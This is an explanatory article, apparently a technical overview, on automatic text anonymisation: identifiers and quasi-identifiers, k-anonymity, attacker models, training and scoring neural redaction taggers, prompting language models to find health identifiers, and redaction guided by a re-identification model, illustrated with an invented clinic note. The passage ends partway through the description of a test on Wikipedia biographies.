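# Automatic text anonymisation with neural models: training redaction systems and testing them against re-identification

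## What anonymising a text means and whom it must stop

Text anonymisation means changing a document so that nobody can tell which people it concerns. Hospitals anonymise clinic notes before outside researchers read them, and some courts anonymise judgments. Companies anonymise customers' messages before using them to train a language model (a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language). They do this mostly for practical reasons, because a hospital can hardly ask ten thousand patients for consent to share their notes, and European data protection law does not apply to truly anonymous information. But the details that make a document worth sharing often also reveal whom it is about. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (Deußer, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) defines anonymisation as preventing anyone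 from re-identifying the individuals, directly or indirectly, while keeping the text as useful as possible for later work.

Some neural models now find and remove the words that reveal a person's identity, and others try to identify the person from the remaining text.

### One note and its details

The following clinic note is invented, and so are the patient and the island.

> Marian Tolley, 52, the only vet on the island of Skerrin, slipped in her kitchen on 3 March 2025 and broke her left hip. A bone scan showed osteoporosis.

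A direct identifier is information that points to one person by itself, such as a full name or a phone number. A quasi-identifier does not single anyone out by itself but may do so in combination with others. In *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022) count information as a quasi-identifier only if an outsider could already know it about the person or could find it out legally. Where someone lives and the date of a hospital admission meet this condition, but the exact time someone went to the grocery store does not. They also mark confidential attributes, which are facts such as religion or illness that could harm the person if they came out. These attributes rarely help to identify anyone because outsiders rarely know them.

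| Detail | Kind | Who outside the clinic could know it |
|---|---|---|
| Marian Tolley | direct identifier | anyone |
| 52, a woman | quasi-identifiers | friends, readers of public records |
| the only vet, Skerrin | quasi-identifiers | the whole island, anyone who looks up the practice |
| 3 March 2025 | quasi-identifier | neighbours who saw the ambulance |
| broken left hip | confidential, and here also a quasi-identifier | anyone who saw her on crutches |
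| osteoporosis (thinning of the bones) | confidential | normally nobody |

Deciding whether a detail is identifying or only private requires judgement about people and places. A hip fracture would not help anyone find a patient in a large city, but it could on Skerrin, where the injury is common knowledge.

Direct identifiers are a small part of what a careful reader would hide. Pilán and colleagues had law students mark the personal information in 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, with one named person to protect in each. Of the 155,006 mentions they marked, the students labelled 4.4% as direct identifiers and 63% as quasi-identifiers, and left the remaining 32% readable.

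### Why deleting the name fails

The best-known evidence that ordinary details can identify people comes from tabular data. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used summaries of the 1990 US census to estimate that 87% of the population, 216 million of 248 million people, were likely to have a unique combination of five-digit ZIP code (the US postal code), sex and full date of birth. With town in place of ZIP code, the figure was 53%, and with county it was 18%.

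Sex, birth date and ZIP code can together identify a person largely because there are far more possible combinations than people. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, two sexes, five ZIP codes and a hundred years of birth dates make 365,000 combinations, and the city had only 54,805 voters. Sweeney bought the city's voter list for twenty dollars. It also gave names and addresses, so it could be used to identify people in other data. A state agency had passed on the medical records of about 135,000 state employees and their families, including the governor, William Weld, believing the records were anonymous. Six people on the voter list had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his ZIP code.

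The 87% figure is probably too high. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not explain the gap for certain, but suspected the 1990 data, whose complete count could not be queried by ZIP code. On either figure, most Americans are unique. Golle also found that replacing the full date of birth with only the year reduced the share of unique people from 63% to 0.2%, which is more useful to someone anonymising a document.

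A unique combination of personal details identifies someone only if another record links it to a name. According to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), Sweeney later tested this on volunteers who had given their DNA data to the Personal Genome Project. Of the roughly 579 who had also supplied ZIP code, birth date and sex, Sweeney named 241, or 42%, from voter rolls and other public records. The project confirmed 97% of those names, allowing for nicknames.

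Running text is harder to protect than a table, because nobody can say in advance which words will help identify someone, as a ZIP code does. Marian Tolley's note is identifying even without a birth date, because thousands of people are vets and some hundreds might live on Skerrin, but only one person is both. The rarity of a value matters more than the number of values left. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAT-Bench* that a 30-year-old female chief executive is easier to find than a 50-year-old male one, though both descriptions have the same number of parts. A fixed list of things to delete therefore cannot be complete. The US health privacy law HIPAA names 18 types of identifying information. Pilán and colleagues call removing those types de-identification, and distinguish it from anonymisation for this reason.

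The usual automatic tool is a named-entity recogniser, a model that tags names, places, organisations and dates. It would remove the patient's name, the island's name and the date from the Skerrin note, but the note would still describe a woman of 52 who is the only vet on an island. Few people would search through every small island with a single vet, but a language model that issues its own web searches might. In *AgentDoxx* (2026), at least one such attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of transcripts after masking of this kind.

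### Hiding in a group

The classic remedy for tables is to make sure that no one can be singled out. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) defines a table as k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least k rows. Each person then shares those values with at least k−1 others. Suppose the clinic wants to release five records, all of women.

| Row | As recorded | As released | Diagnosis |
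|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Tolley) | 52, vet, Skerrin | 50–59, professional, northern islands | osteoporosis |
| 2 | 58, teacher, Hallay | 50–59, professional, northern islands | osteoporosis |
| 3 | 31, fisher, Skerrin | 30–39, manual worker, northern islands | asthma |
| 4 | 34, builder, Hallay | 30–39, manual worker, northern islands | diabetes |
| 5 | 37, fisher, Hallay | 30–39, manual worker, northern islands | asthma |

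In the original table every row is different, so k is 1. In the released version rows 1 and 2 match, and so do rows 3, 4 and 5. The value of k is the size of the smallest group, so the table is 2-anonymous. A neighbour who knows that the vet is in the table finds two candidate rows and has an even chance of picking hers. Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) explain in *Anonymous in Name Only* that, in general, the chance of a correct match is at most 1/k.

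The neighbour still learns the diagnosis, because both candidate rows contain the same one. Sweeney's example table has the same problem, since two matching rows both list hypertension. The literature separates identity disclosure (linking a record to a person) from attribute disclosure (learning a confidential fact about a person, with or without that link). k-anonymity limits identity disclosure but can fail to prevent attribute disclosure.

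K-anonymity also assumes that whoever holds the data can tell which columns an outsider might match against other sources. Sweeney stated this assumption openly and conceded that it can fail, since the holder cannot know everything that each recipient knows. The assumption is much weaker for free text, and k-anonymity makes the text less useful. Google's parent company Alphabet, which has to share search data with competitors under EU law, proposed k-anonymity with k = 30 for the query text and k = 5 for the query together with its metadata. The first version would have dropped every query below the threshold. The European Commission rejected it, arguing that other methods would do less damage to the data. Sánchez and colleagues think the Commission chose badly and gave up a guarantee for rules of thumb. Both sides have a point, and every method for text involves the same conflict between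 protection and usefulness.

### Anonymous to whom

If the name, the island and the date are removed from the note, a statistician abroad will probably never learn whom it describes, but anyone on Skerrin would know at once. In its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, therefore judges anonymity separately for each party that might get hold of the data. Its list of possible attackers includes neighbours, colleagues, investigative journalists and criminals. In *Conformal Privacy Auditing*, Huang, Haffari and colleagues (2026) call leakage "attacker-relative" and ask testers to specify the attacker before they measure anything. If the attacker's model, prompt or snapshot of the web changes, the test must be recalibrated before its statistical guarantee holds again.

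The risk of re-identification depends heavily on background knowledge, the outside information an attacker brings, such as a patient register, a staff directory, gossip or the whole web. Pilán and colleagues told their students to treat anything they could typically find on the web as known, except the court judgments themselves. The court publishes these online, so an attacker could find the original by searching for a phrase from the anonymised text, and counting them as background knowledge would have made the exercise pointless. Anyone anonymising a clinic note or an interview transcript should check whether the original, or something close to it, is online too, because it would then count as background knowledge. The risk also depends on whether the attacker knows that the target is in the data, as the neighbour above did.

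The attacker may have a candidate list, a fixed set of people to choose from. Huang and colleagues call the setting a closed world when the right person is certain to be on the list, and an open world when that person may be missing. With a list of the clinic's 200 patients, a blind guess is right once in 200 tries, and the word "vet" may be enough to identify the patient. With no list, the attacker has to come up with a name and may confidently give a wrong one. Success rates against 200 candidates and against the open web therefore measure different things, and a low rate on one is weak evidence of a low rate on the other.

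The effort needed to re-identify someone can be measured in hours and money. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) attacked Google search data that had gone through the Commission's measures. They picked 98,501 real people, such as conference and sports participants, built profiles of them from public sources and looked for their searches in the data. Google staff checked each suspected match. The researchers found 0.094% of their targets, at an average of three hours or €105 per confirmed match, which they thought was too little to deter anyone. The EDPB expects AI agents to lower such costs further.

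Finally, someone has to decide what counts as successful re-identification. The attacker might have to find the right name, or only narrow the candidates to a short list. Krčo and colleagues count a person as re-identified when fewer than five people are likely to share the details that the attacker recovered. Under the EDPB's draft, re-identifying one person in a large dataset is enough, but a correct guess does not count if the attacker cannot tell it from the wrong ones. These choices can reverse a verdict, and they explain much of the disagreement between two studies of the same anonymisation measures. d'Entremont and colleagues judged the risk of identification in the search data insignificant because their rate was below 0.47%, a limit they had set beforehand that took into account the contractual and technical controls on recipients. Sánchez and colleagues studied data that had gone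 through the same measures, found numerous people and private facts with simple, automatable searches, and concluded that the data were not anonymous.

### The person, the writer and the trait

People use "anonymise" for three tasks that need different tools. The most common, and the main one here, is hiding the identity of the person the text describes, in this case Marian Tolley.

Hiding the writer of a text is a separate task from hiding the people it describes. The doctor who wrote a note may have habits of phrasing that match other notes or a blog, and anonymising the patient's details doesn't change those habits. Deußer and colleagues treat authorship anonymisation as a specialised subfield. The two tasks are easy to confuse with search queries, since the person typing may be looking for someone else. The Commission's measures protect the people who search, and d'Entremont and colleagues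 warn that personal information about the people searched for can remain in the data. Queries can also identify the person who typed them. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million queries from some 650,000 users under pseudonyms, and journalists identified one user from her searches.

The remaining task is to hide a sensitive trait, whoever the person is. Even with the sentence about the bone scan deleted, a doctor would still suspect osteoporosis in a woman of 52 who breaks her hip by slipping in a kitchen. In *GRASP* (2026), the attacker is a language model that reads harmless-looking text and predicts each private attribute with a confidence score. Guessing personal facts in this way, called attribute inference, can also help identify the person, because age, job and home town are quasi-identifiers. Still, a text can hide its subject's name but reveal her illness, or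 the reverse.

### The order of work

Anonymising the Skerrin note starts with finding the spans, the continuous stretches of words that could identify Tolley, including "the only vet", which looks harmless. The anonymiser then replaces each span with a placeholder or something vaguer, such as "a professional in a rural area". Next, someone has to check utility, which means whether the note still serves the purpose for which the clinic shares it. A study of hip fractures needs the fracture and a rough age, but not the island. A person or a model with stated background knowledge and a stated budget then attacks the result by trying to identify Tolley from it. Preferably, this attacker played no part in the cleaning. The clinic can then publish the note, share it only with recipients it controls, withhold it, or return to the first step with what the attack revealed.

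## Training a detector on human-labelled identifiers

A program can learn to find revealing spans by training on documents in which people have already marked them. The marks can also be used to test the program, because they show what it should have found.

### From marked spans to a trained model

*Evaluating the risk of sharing a de-identified text*, a chapter by Norway's welfare agency, NAV, in *The CLEANUP guide* (2024), which NAV wrote with the Norwegian Computing Center (NR), advises starting with written labelling guidelines. These define each kind of identifier, give examples and settle unclear cases, many of which turn up only after a first round of marking. The guide also recommends having several people mark each document so that they catch one another's omissions, although the same budget then covers fewer documents. The guidelines have to cover more than names. NAV's *Identifying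 personal information in text* gives the example of Ole, a carpenter who goes to church every Sunday. His trade and his churchgoing could both help someone identify him.

Suppose an annotator marks five spans in the Skerrin note: "Marian Tolley", "52", "the only vet", "Skerrin" and "3 March 2025". The annotator leaves the fracture and the osteoporosis unmarked because the clinic is sharing the note for a study of fractures. Software then uses the marks to give each token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) one tag: B if it begins a span, I if it comes later in a span, and O if it is outside all spans.

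| Token | Marian | Tolley | , | 52 | , | the | only | vet | on | the | island | of | Skerrin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | B | I | O | B | O | B | I | I | O | O | O | O | B |

The model that learns these tags is usually an encoder, a neural network that turns each token into a list of numbers that depends on the words on both sides of it. Developers start with an encoder that has learned a language by guessing hidden words in large amounts of text. They add a small output layer that gives each token a probability for B, I and O, then continue training on the marked documents. Because the model uses context, it can treat "May" as a month in one note and a patient's name in another.

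Suppose the model at first gives "vet" a probability of 0.05 for B, 0.35 for I and 0.60 for O. The correct tag is I. The cross-entropy loss for a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of its correct tag, here −ln 0.35, or about 1.05. If training raises that probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11. Training repeatedly adjusts the network to lower the total loss over all tokens.

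An ordinary loss penalises a missed identifier and a needlessly masked word equally, but for anonymisation a miss is usually far worse. Developers can correct for this during training by multiplying the loss on marked tokens, for example by ten, which raises the loss on "vet" to 10.5. After training, they can also lower the threshold, the probability above which the tool masks a token. The probability that "vet" belongs to a span is 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.40, so the word stays readable at the usual threshold of 0.5. At 0.3 the tool masks it, along with more harmless words elsewhere.

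The two corrections have much the same effect. If a perfectly fitted model would give a token the masking probability p, the same model trained with a factor w would give it wp / (wp + 1 − p). This is above 0.5 when p is above 1/(1 + w), so training with a factor of ten has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.09.

A current example is Privacy Filter, which OpenAI (2026) released for public download in April. OpenAI started from a small language model that predicts the next word, let it use the words on both sides of each token, and replaced its output layer with one that labels tokens. The labels cover eight categories, including private persons, addresses, dates and account numbers. Each category has four tags, for the beginning, inside and end of a span and for single-token spans, and an "outside" tag brings the total to 33. Picking the likeliest tag for each token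 separately can produce invalid sequences, such as a span that ends without having begun, so the software looks for the highest-scoring valid sequence. Users can adjust this search to favour more and longer spans.

Marian Tolley's occupation fits none of Privacy Filter's eight categories, so without further training the model would probably leave "the only vet" in the note. OpenAI warns in its announcement that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool".

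### The Text Anonymization Benchmark

Public training material is scarce because the documents that most need anonymising cannot be published. Pilán and colleagues got round this by using 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which the court publishes in full with the applicants' consent. Their benchmark uses 1,014 judgments for training, 127 for tuning and 127 for the final test.

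Twelve law students spent about 800 hours marking the judgments, or 22 minutes per judgment. Software had already marked likely names, dates and numbers, but the students still had to correct or add 24% of all mentions. They gave each mention one of eight types, such as person, place, date or demographic detail, and decided whether to mask it to protect the person named in the task. Students also reviewed each other's work, and in doubtful cases they tried to find the person on the web.

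A span's type is often not enough to decide whether to mask it. The student annotators masked 93% of codes, such as case numbers, and 90% of dates, but only 48% of demographic details and 32% of organisation names. A tool that masks every organisation therefore removes the names of many ministries and courts that would not help anyone identify the applicant.

The students also linked different expressions for the same thing, such as "Religious Society of Friends" and "Quakers". Linguists call this co-reference, and it matters because an identifier is hidden only if every mention of it is removed. If a longer version of the clinic note named Marian Tolley four times and the tool missed one "Mrs Tolley", the reader would still learn her surname.

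### Counting what a tool finds and misses

Suppose a tool masks "Marian Tolley", "Skerrin", "3 March 2025" and "osteoporosis" in the note. It has found three of the annotator's five spans (true positives) and missed two, "52" and "the only vet" (false negatives). It has also masked "osteoporosis", which the annotator left readable (a false positive). Recall is the share of true identifiers that the tool removed, and precision is the share of its removals that were true identifiers.

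> recall = 3 / (3 + 2) = 60%
>
> precision = 3 / (3 + 1) = 75%

Recall indicates how well a tool protects people, and precision roughly indicates how much useful text survives. Pilán and colleagues changed both measures to suit anonymisation. They compute recall separately for direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers, and they count entities instead of mentions. An entity, such as a person with all her name variants, counts as found only if the tool has masked every mention of it. In the example with four mentions of Tolley, the tool masked three, so its ordinary recall is three out of four but its entity recall is zero out of one.

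For precision, they weight each masked token by its information content, −log P, where P is the probability a language model gives that token based on the text still readable around it. Masking an easily guessed word removes little information. Suppose a tool correctly masks "Skerrin" and wrongly masks one other word, so ordinary precision is 50%. If "Skerrin" has a probability of 1 in 1,024, it carries 10 bits. If the other word is "left", with a probability of 1 in 2, it carries 1 bit and weighted precision is 10/11, or 91%. If it is "osteoporosis", at 1 in 64, it carries 6 bits and weighted precision is 10/16, or 63%. The weighting is only a proxy for usefulness, since a researcher may need a diagnosis that a language model could have guessed from the symptoms.

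In 2022, Pilán and colleagues compared three tools on the 127 test judgments: a general named-entity recogniser; Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector, which combines such a recogniser with rules; and Longformer, an encoder that takes in up to 4,096 tokens at once. They trained Longformer on the benchmark, multiplying the loss on marked tokens by ten.

| Tool (2022) | Direct identifiers found | Quasi-identifiers found | Weighted precision |
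|---|---|---|---|
| General recogniser | 94.0% | 87.4% | 51.5% |
| Presidio, default settings | 46.0% | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| Longformer, trained on the benchmark | 100% | 91.6% | 85.0% |

Presidio's ordinary recall was 71%, but it missed more than half of the direct identifiers. It had no category for the court's case numbers, which anyone can use to look up an applicant. The general recogniser caught these numbers only because it masked long numbers of any kind.

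These scores are out of date, but the effect of the settings is still useful to know. On the tuning set, raising the factor on marked tokens from one to ten increased Longformer's recall on quasi-identifiers from 85% to 94% but lowered its weighted precision from 93% to 81%. With the factor still at ten, limiting the model to 32 tokens at a time lowered weighted precision to 51%. Context evidently helps a model mostly to recognise which text doesn't need masking.

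Even the trained model's recall was too low for fully automatic use. Researchers at Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg (2025), who are training language models to anonymise German court verdicts, consider recall above 99% mandatory. They see full automation as the only way to publish as many as 1.5 million verdicts a year. Even at 99% recall, about a quarter of verdicts with 30 identifiers each would keep at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26%), assuming misses occur independently.

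### Where recall misleads

Suppose that a longer record about Marian Tolley contains ten marked identifiers. Tool A misses two, her marital status and her nationality, so its recall is 80%. Tool B misses only her date of birth, so its recall is 90%. If Skerrin has 500 inhabitants, a neighbour who reads tool A's output still has a couple of hundred people to choose from. But tool B's output almost certainly singles her out, because a full date of birth is nearly always unique among 500 people. Separating direct identifiers from quasi-identifiers doesn't help, since all three facts are quasi-identifiers. The remedy is to estimate how many people share the remaining facts, for example from population statistics.

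Manzanares-Salor, Sánchez and Lison argue in *Evaluating the disclosure risk of anonymized documents* (2024) that recall "is not a risk metric". They also object that human labels are subjective and contain errors, and that recall assumes a single correct answer although several different maskings of a text may all protect the person.

For example, a letter might mention that a man teaches chemistry and lives in a village with one school. One annotator masks the job and another masks the village. Either choice may be enough, since the combination identifies him. Pilán and colleagues keep each annotator's version and average over them, but this can still lower the recall of safe output. A tool that masks only the job has a recall of 50%, because it agrees fully with one annotator and not at all with the other, although its output is as safe as the first annotator's. Only a tool that masks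 both facts reaches 100%. In training, a model that learns from both annotators might follow the second on the job and the first on the village, and so leave both facts readable. A low threshold makes this less likely, but the model then masks more than necessary.

Annotators often disagree about how to label identifiers. When students marked the same court judgment, they gave 67% of spans the same label: direct identifier, quasi-identifier or harmless. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement must come from carelessness and some from legitimate choices, but the labels do not show which.

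Labels remain useful because the same labelled collection works for every new version of a tool. An attack test, as NAV points out, has to be repeated whenever the developers change the tool. Low recall on direct identifiers is also a clear failure, because adequate masking always removes the person's name. High recall on quasi-identifiers is much weaker evidence of safety.

### Deciding which detected spans to mask

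A single tagger has to both find personal information and judge whether it is dangerous, which are different problems. *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (Papadopoulou, Lison and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in March 2026) separates them. A recogniser proposes spans, and a risk indicator then selects which of them to mask.

The recogniser needs no hand-marked documents. From Wikidata, a public database of facts about people and things, the researchers chose 240 properties that describe people, such as position held, religion and manner of death. They listed the values of these properties and used the lists and an ordinary named-entity recogniser to tag 5,000 court cases and Wikipedia summaries automatically. They then trained an encoder on the result. The encoder learned to detect words like "architect", which the ordinary recogniser missed. On the court benchmark,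 it found 93% of the tokens that annotators had marked as personal information of any kind, but 37% of what it flagged was not personal information according to the annotators.

The team tried five indicators for the decision that follows:

- **Word probabilities.** A language model estimates how predictable each span is from its context, on the theory that surprising spans are specific and therefore risky. A small classifier turns these numbers and the span's type into a decision.
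- **Span classification.** A larger classifier also uses the words of the span itself.
- **Perturbation.** The software masks one span and measures how much harder another becomes to predict. In a biography of a man named Michael Linder, masking "television producer" lowered the log-probability of "American" from −0.006 to −2.062, so the job is a clue to the nationality.
- **Sequence labelling.** An encoder trained on the annotators' masking decisions tags the whole text, and the tool masks a detected span if the encoder flags any token in it.
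- **Web search.** The software searches for the person's name and then for each span alone. It flags a span if the top twenty results of the two searches share a page. A variant uses only the number of hits.

The table gives the results on the court benchmark when the recogniser had supplied the spans.

| Rule for masking | Direct identifiers found | Quasi-identifiers found | Weighted precision |
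|---|---|---|---|
| Mask every detected span | 98% | 94% | 52% |
| Word probabilities | 98% | 86% | 60% |
| Span classification | 98% | 86% | 76% |
| Perturbation | 98% | 94% | 52% |
| Sequence labelling | 98% | 90% | 84% |
| Web search, shared pages | 43% | 1% | 99% |
| Web search, number of hits | 90% | 92% | 51% |

Sequence labelling gave the best balance, but it depends most on marked documents from the same field, which most organisations do not have. The classifier on word probabilities reached its best performance after about 1% of the training data, and span classification after about 10%, so they may suit a clinic that can mark only a few notes. Perturbation was a good idea but failed in practice, because the researchers' formula set a threshold that made the software mask nearly everything. In a test on hand-marked spans, masking a span whenever at least three indicators agreed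 found all direct identifiers and 99% of quasi-identifiers. Its weighted precision was 64%, compared with 56% for masking everything.

The poor result for web search should be treated with some caution. Papadopoulou and colleagues searched for one span at a time to limit the number of queries, so their software could not detect spans that are revealing only in combination, such as "vet" and "Skerrin". The evaluation also favours the other methods, because word probabilities, span classification and sequence labelling all learn from the annotators' decisions. Their scores show how closely they match the choices of the law students who did the annotation, not whether a stranger could still identify the applicant. A different approach does without these labels and uses a re-identification model to find which words to remove.

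### Asking a language model to find the identifiers

A large language model can detect identifiers without training on labelled documents. The user describes what counts as an identifier and asks the model to return the text with placeholders in place of the identifiers. Early trials with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave fluent results, but Deußer and colleagues note that consistency and completeness remained a problem.

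*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley et al., August 2026) tested eight newer models on 100 notes from the children's cancer service of a Texas hospital. Three annotators had marked 5,322 spans of protected health information (PHI), HIPAA's term for what a hospital must remove. With a prompt listing HIPAA's 18 types of identifier, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 96.0% recall at 88.3% precision. OpenMed PII, a token classifier of the kind described above, reached 80.1% recall at 69.4% precision, and Stanford's clinical tool TiDE reached 75.9% recall. TiDE normally also gets a list of each patient's known identifiers, which the researchers withheld to make the comparison equal. On another 49 notes from the same hospital, with mostly standard identifiers, TiDE reached about 97% recall with or without such a list, and the best language model's lead nearly vanished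 on a score that favours recall. The advantage of prompting therefore seems to depend on how unusual the identifiers are.

Of the 211 identifiers Sonnet missed, 61 were local terms, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital or the name of a building. The researchers added four kinds of local identifier to the prompt, and these misses fell to 13. The longer prompt also made Sonnet mask more clinical content, and precision fell from 88% to 81%. Adding examples of text to leave unmasked raised it to 83%.

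The human labels, which clinical researchers call the gold standard, missed some identifiers. The language models had masked 414 identifiers that the annotators had not marked, and the scoring counted each of these as a false positive. Palacios and colleagues had an expert judge 49 of the disputed cases, covering 22 different terms, from the ten notes in which models and annotators differed most. All 49 were genuine identifiers. Marking these terms wherever they occurred raised the number of identifiers in the ten notes from 1,531 to 1,758. On those notes, the recall of the basic prompt fell from 97.2% to 84.7% after the correction, while the prompt that named local identifiers reached 98.0%. Before the correction, the basic prompt had looked better overall on the full set of notes, largely because it made the same omissions as the annotators. A detector trained on the uncorrected labels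 would have learned to leave those terms readable.

The correction probably overstates how incomplete labels usually are, because the researchers chose the notes with the most disagreement and the models had picked out the terms. The remaining cases among the 414 were not checked. The researchers wrote the improved prompts after studying errors on the same 100 notes, all from one hospital, so gains at another hospital should be smaller. OpenAI also found labelling errors in a public test set of synthetic text when it evaluated Privacy Filter on it. After correcting them, it measured precision of 96.79% instead of 94.04%, with recall almost unchanged at 98%.

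Prompting also has practical weaknesses. With the basic prompt, the open model GPT-oss-120B masked so much that its precision was 19.8%, and a smaller version sometimes stopped before the end of a note. Naming local identifiers in the prompt lowered the recall of another model, MiniMax M2.5, by 14 points. The researchers also tried 14 ways of having several model calls check or vote on one another's output, but none had a higher combined score for precision and recall than a single call with a good prompt. The notes also have to be sent to wherever the model runs. Under the hospital's contract, its cloud provider neither kept the notes nor trained on them, whereas a small detector like Privacy Filter can run on a laptop.

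The study also did not test whether a model notices ordinary facts that identify someone only in combination. HIPAA's list does not name occupations, so the clinic on Skerrin would have to add them to the prompt. Someone should then read each item that only the model masked, and not the annotators, before counting it as an error.

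## Learning what to redact from a re-identification model

A detector trained on human labels learns which words the annotators thought were revealing. Developers can instead train a model to identify people from text, then remove the words that let it identify them. This method doesn't need annotated documents, but it does need a list of people and some facts about each.

The idea predates the neural models now used for it. Cumby and Ghani's 2011 paper *A Machine Learning Based System for Semi-Automatically Redacting Documents* described a tool that the consulting company Accenture used to hide which client a project document was about. They trained a simple word-counting classifier to recognise 450 clients. The software suggested words to remove until the classifier ranked other clients above the right one, and a person reviewed the suggestions. For a document about the retailer Carrefour,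 where the food company Danone was the next most likely client, the tool first suggested words that distinguish the two companies. If the user asked for more protection, it also suggested broader words such as "retail" and "Paris".

*Bootstrapping Text Anonymization Models with Distant Supervision* (2022) uses an index instead of a classifier. For each term, such as "vet" or "Skerrin", the index lists everyone in a database whom the term fits. The software masks any term that fits fewer than k people, then checks combinations of terms. Only Tolley is on the lists for both "vet" and "Skerrin", so the software must mask one of those terms. The method works only for facts that the database contains and the software recognises in the text.

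### The smallest mask that hides a person

Morris, Chiu and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Text Deidentification*, replaced the index with a neural re-identification model, which can also use clues that match no database entry word for word. The model reads a document x with some words masked and gives each person y on a candidate list a probability, p(y | x, z). The mask z is a string of zeros and ones, one for each word, where 1 means that the word is hidden. The software knows whom the document is about, and has to solve this problem:

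The goal is to mask as few words as possible while keeping the true person out of the K people to whom the re-identification model gives the highest probabilities.

At least K other people must rank above the true person, so one is enough when K = 1, but eight are needed when K = 8.

K-anonymity inspired this condition, which is weaker because it does not limit the attacker's chance of a correct match to 1/k. For example, the true person might rank second with a probability of 45%, behind someone with 46%.

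A document of 100 words has 2¹⁰⁰ possible masks, too many to check, so Morris and colleagues use a greedy search. It tries hiding each remaining word, keeps the mask that lowers the true person's probability most, and repeats until the condition holds. They also tried beam search, which kept four partial solutions at each step. At K = 1, beam search masked 14.96% of words, compared with 15.46% for greedy search, and gave nearly the same protection, but it took more than three times as long.

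Greedy search also takes a lot of computation. To mask 44 words in a 100-word document, the software has to run the model on 100 versions of the text, then 99, and so on down to 57, for a total of about 3,450 versions.

### Scoring a text against every profile

The re-identification model consists of two encoders. One turns the masked document into a list of numbers. The other does the same for a profile, which is a table of facts about one person, such as name, date of birth and occupation. The model scores how well they match with a dot product: it multiplies the numbers in corresponding positions and adds the results. For the lists (2, 1) and (3, 4), the score is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. A softmax then converts the scores for all profiles into probabilities that add up to 1:

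> p(person i | x, z) = exp(score of i) / sum of exp(score of j) over all people j

Because the exponential grows so quickly, a lead of a few points makes the model almost certain.

Each training example pairs a document with the correct profile. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that profile. This is the same loss as in the earlier tagging example, except that the model chooses among hundreds of thousands of people instead of three tags. Three features of the training matter for redaction.

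During the search, the model has to judge texts with one word masked and texts with half their words masked. Morris and colleagues therefore vary the amount of masking during training. Each time the model trains on a document, they draw a new number between zero and the document's length and hide that many words at random, which is half of them on average. Masking at a fixed rate, such as the 15% common for language encoders, would give the model little training on heavily masked text. In a trial with a tenth of the data, random masking raised accuracy from 10.6% to 20.5% on texts with 30% of their words masked.

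Training both encoders at once would be very slow, because any change to the profile encoder changes the numbers for every profile. Morris and colleagues alternate instead. They compute the numbers for all profiles, hold them fixed and train the document encoder for one pass through the data. In the next pass they hold the documents' numbers fixed, train the profile encoder on unmasked text, then recompute the numbers for all profiles. After ten passes they train only the document encoder, because the profile encoder had begun to overfit, fitting the training examples too closely to improve on new ones. In the smaller trial, alternating raised accuracy on unmasked documents from 52.9% to 98.1%, more than any other change, but accuracy on the 30%-masked texts reached only 14.0%.

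They also lengthened the lists of numbers from 768 to 3,072 and used label smoothing, which stops training from pushing the model towards complete certainty. With all the changes, accuracy was 96.4% on unmasked text and 38.3% on the masked text. Full training took about two days on one graphics processor.

### The search on the Skerrin note

Suppose the clinic's candidate list gives the age, job and island of each of the five women in the k-anonymity example. The table below uses invented points to show how much each clue adds to a woman's score, because a real model's numbers have no readable meaning. The search works word by word, but this example treats each clue as one unit.

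| Clue | Tolley (52, vet, Skerrin) | Teacher (58, Hallay) | Fisher (31, Skerrin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Marian Tolley" | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| "the only vet" | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| "Skerrin" | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| "52" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "osteoporosis" | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 4 | 3 |

The builder and the other fisher, both in their thirties and living on Hallay, get no points. No profile lists illnesses, but a model could learn from its training texts that osteoporosis is more common in older women. The teacher gets a point for "the only vet" because both women have professional jobs.

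When nothing is hidden, the model gives Tolley a probability above 99.9%. Hiding her name lowers it to 99.1%, and hiding any other clue leaves it above 99.9%, so the search hides her name first. Hiding "the only vet" next would lower the probability to 78%, compared with 88% for "Skerrin" and about 99% for either "52" or "osteoporosis", so the search hides "the only vet" second.

| Hidden so far | Tolley | Teacher | Fisher on Skerrin | Each of the other two |
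|---|---|---|---|---|
| name | 99.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| name, job | 77.9% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 0.5% |
| name, job, island | 24.2% | 65.9% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

After the third round the teacher ranks first. With K = 1 the search stops, and the clinic has this text:

> █████, 52, █████ on the island of █████, slipped in her kitchen on 3 March 2025 and broke her left hip. A bone scan showed osteoporosis.

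The method picked out "the only vet" without any instruction that jobs can be revealing, and it kept everything a fracture study needs. It also left the age and the accident date in the text. The date stays because no profile contains it, so hiding it would not change any score.

### The test on Wikipedia biographies

Morris and colleagues tested the method on Wikipedia, using the opening text of a biography as the document and the article's information box as the profile. They trained on 582,659 pairs and then redacted 1,000 biographies that the model had not trained on. The attackers had to pick the right person from 728,321 profiles.

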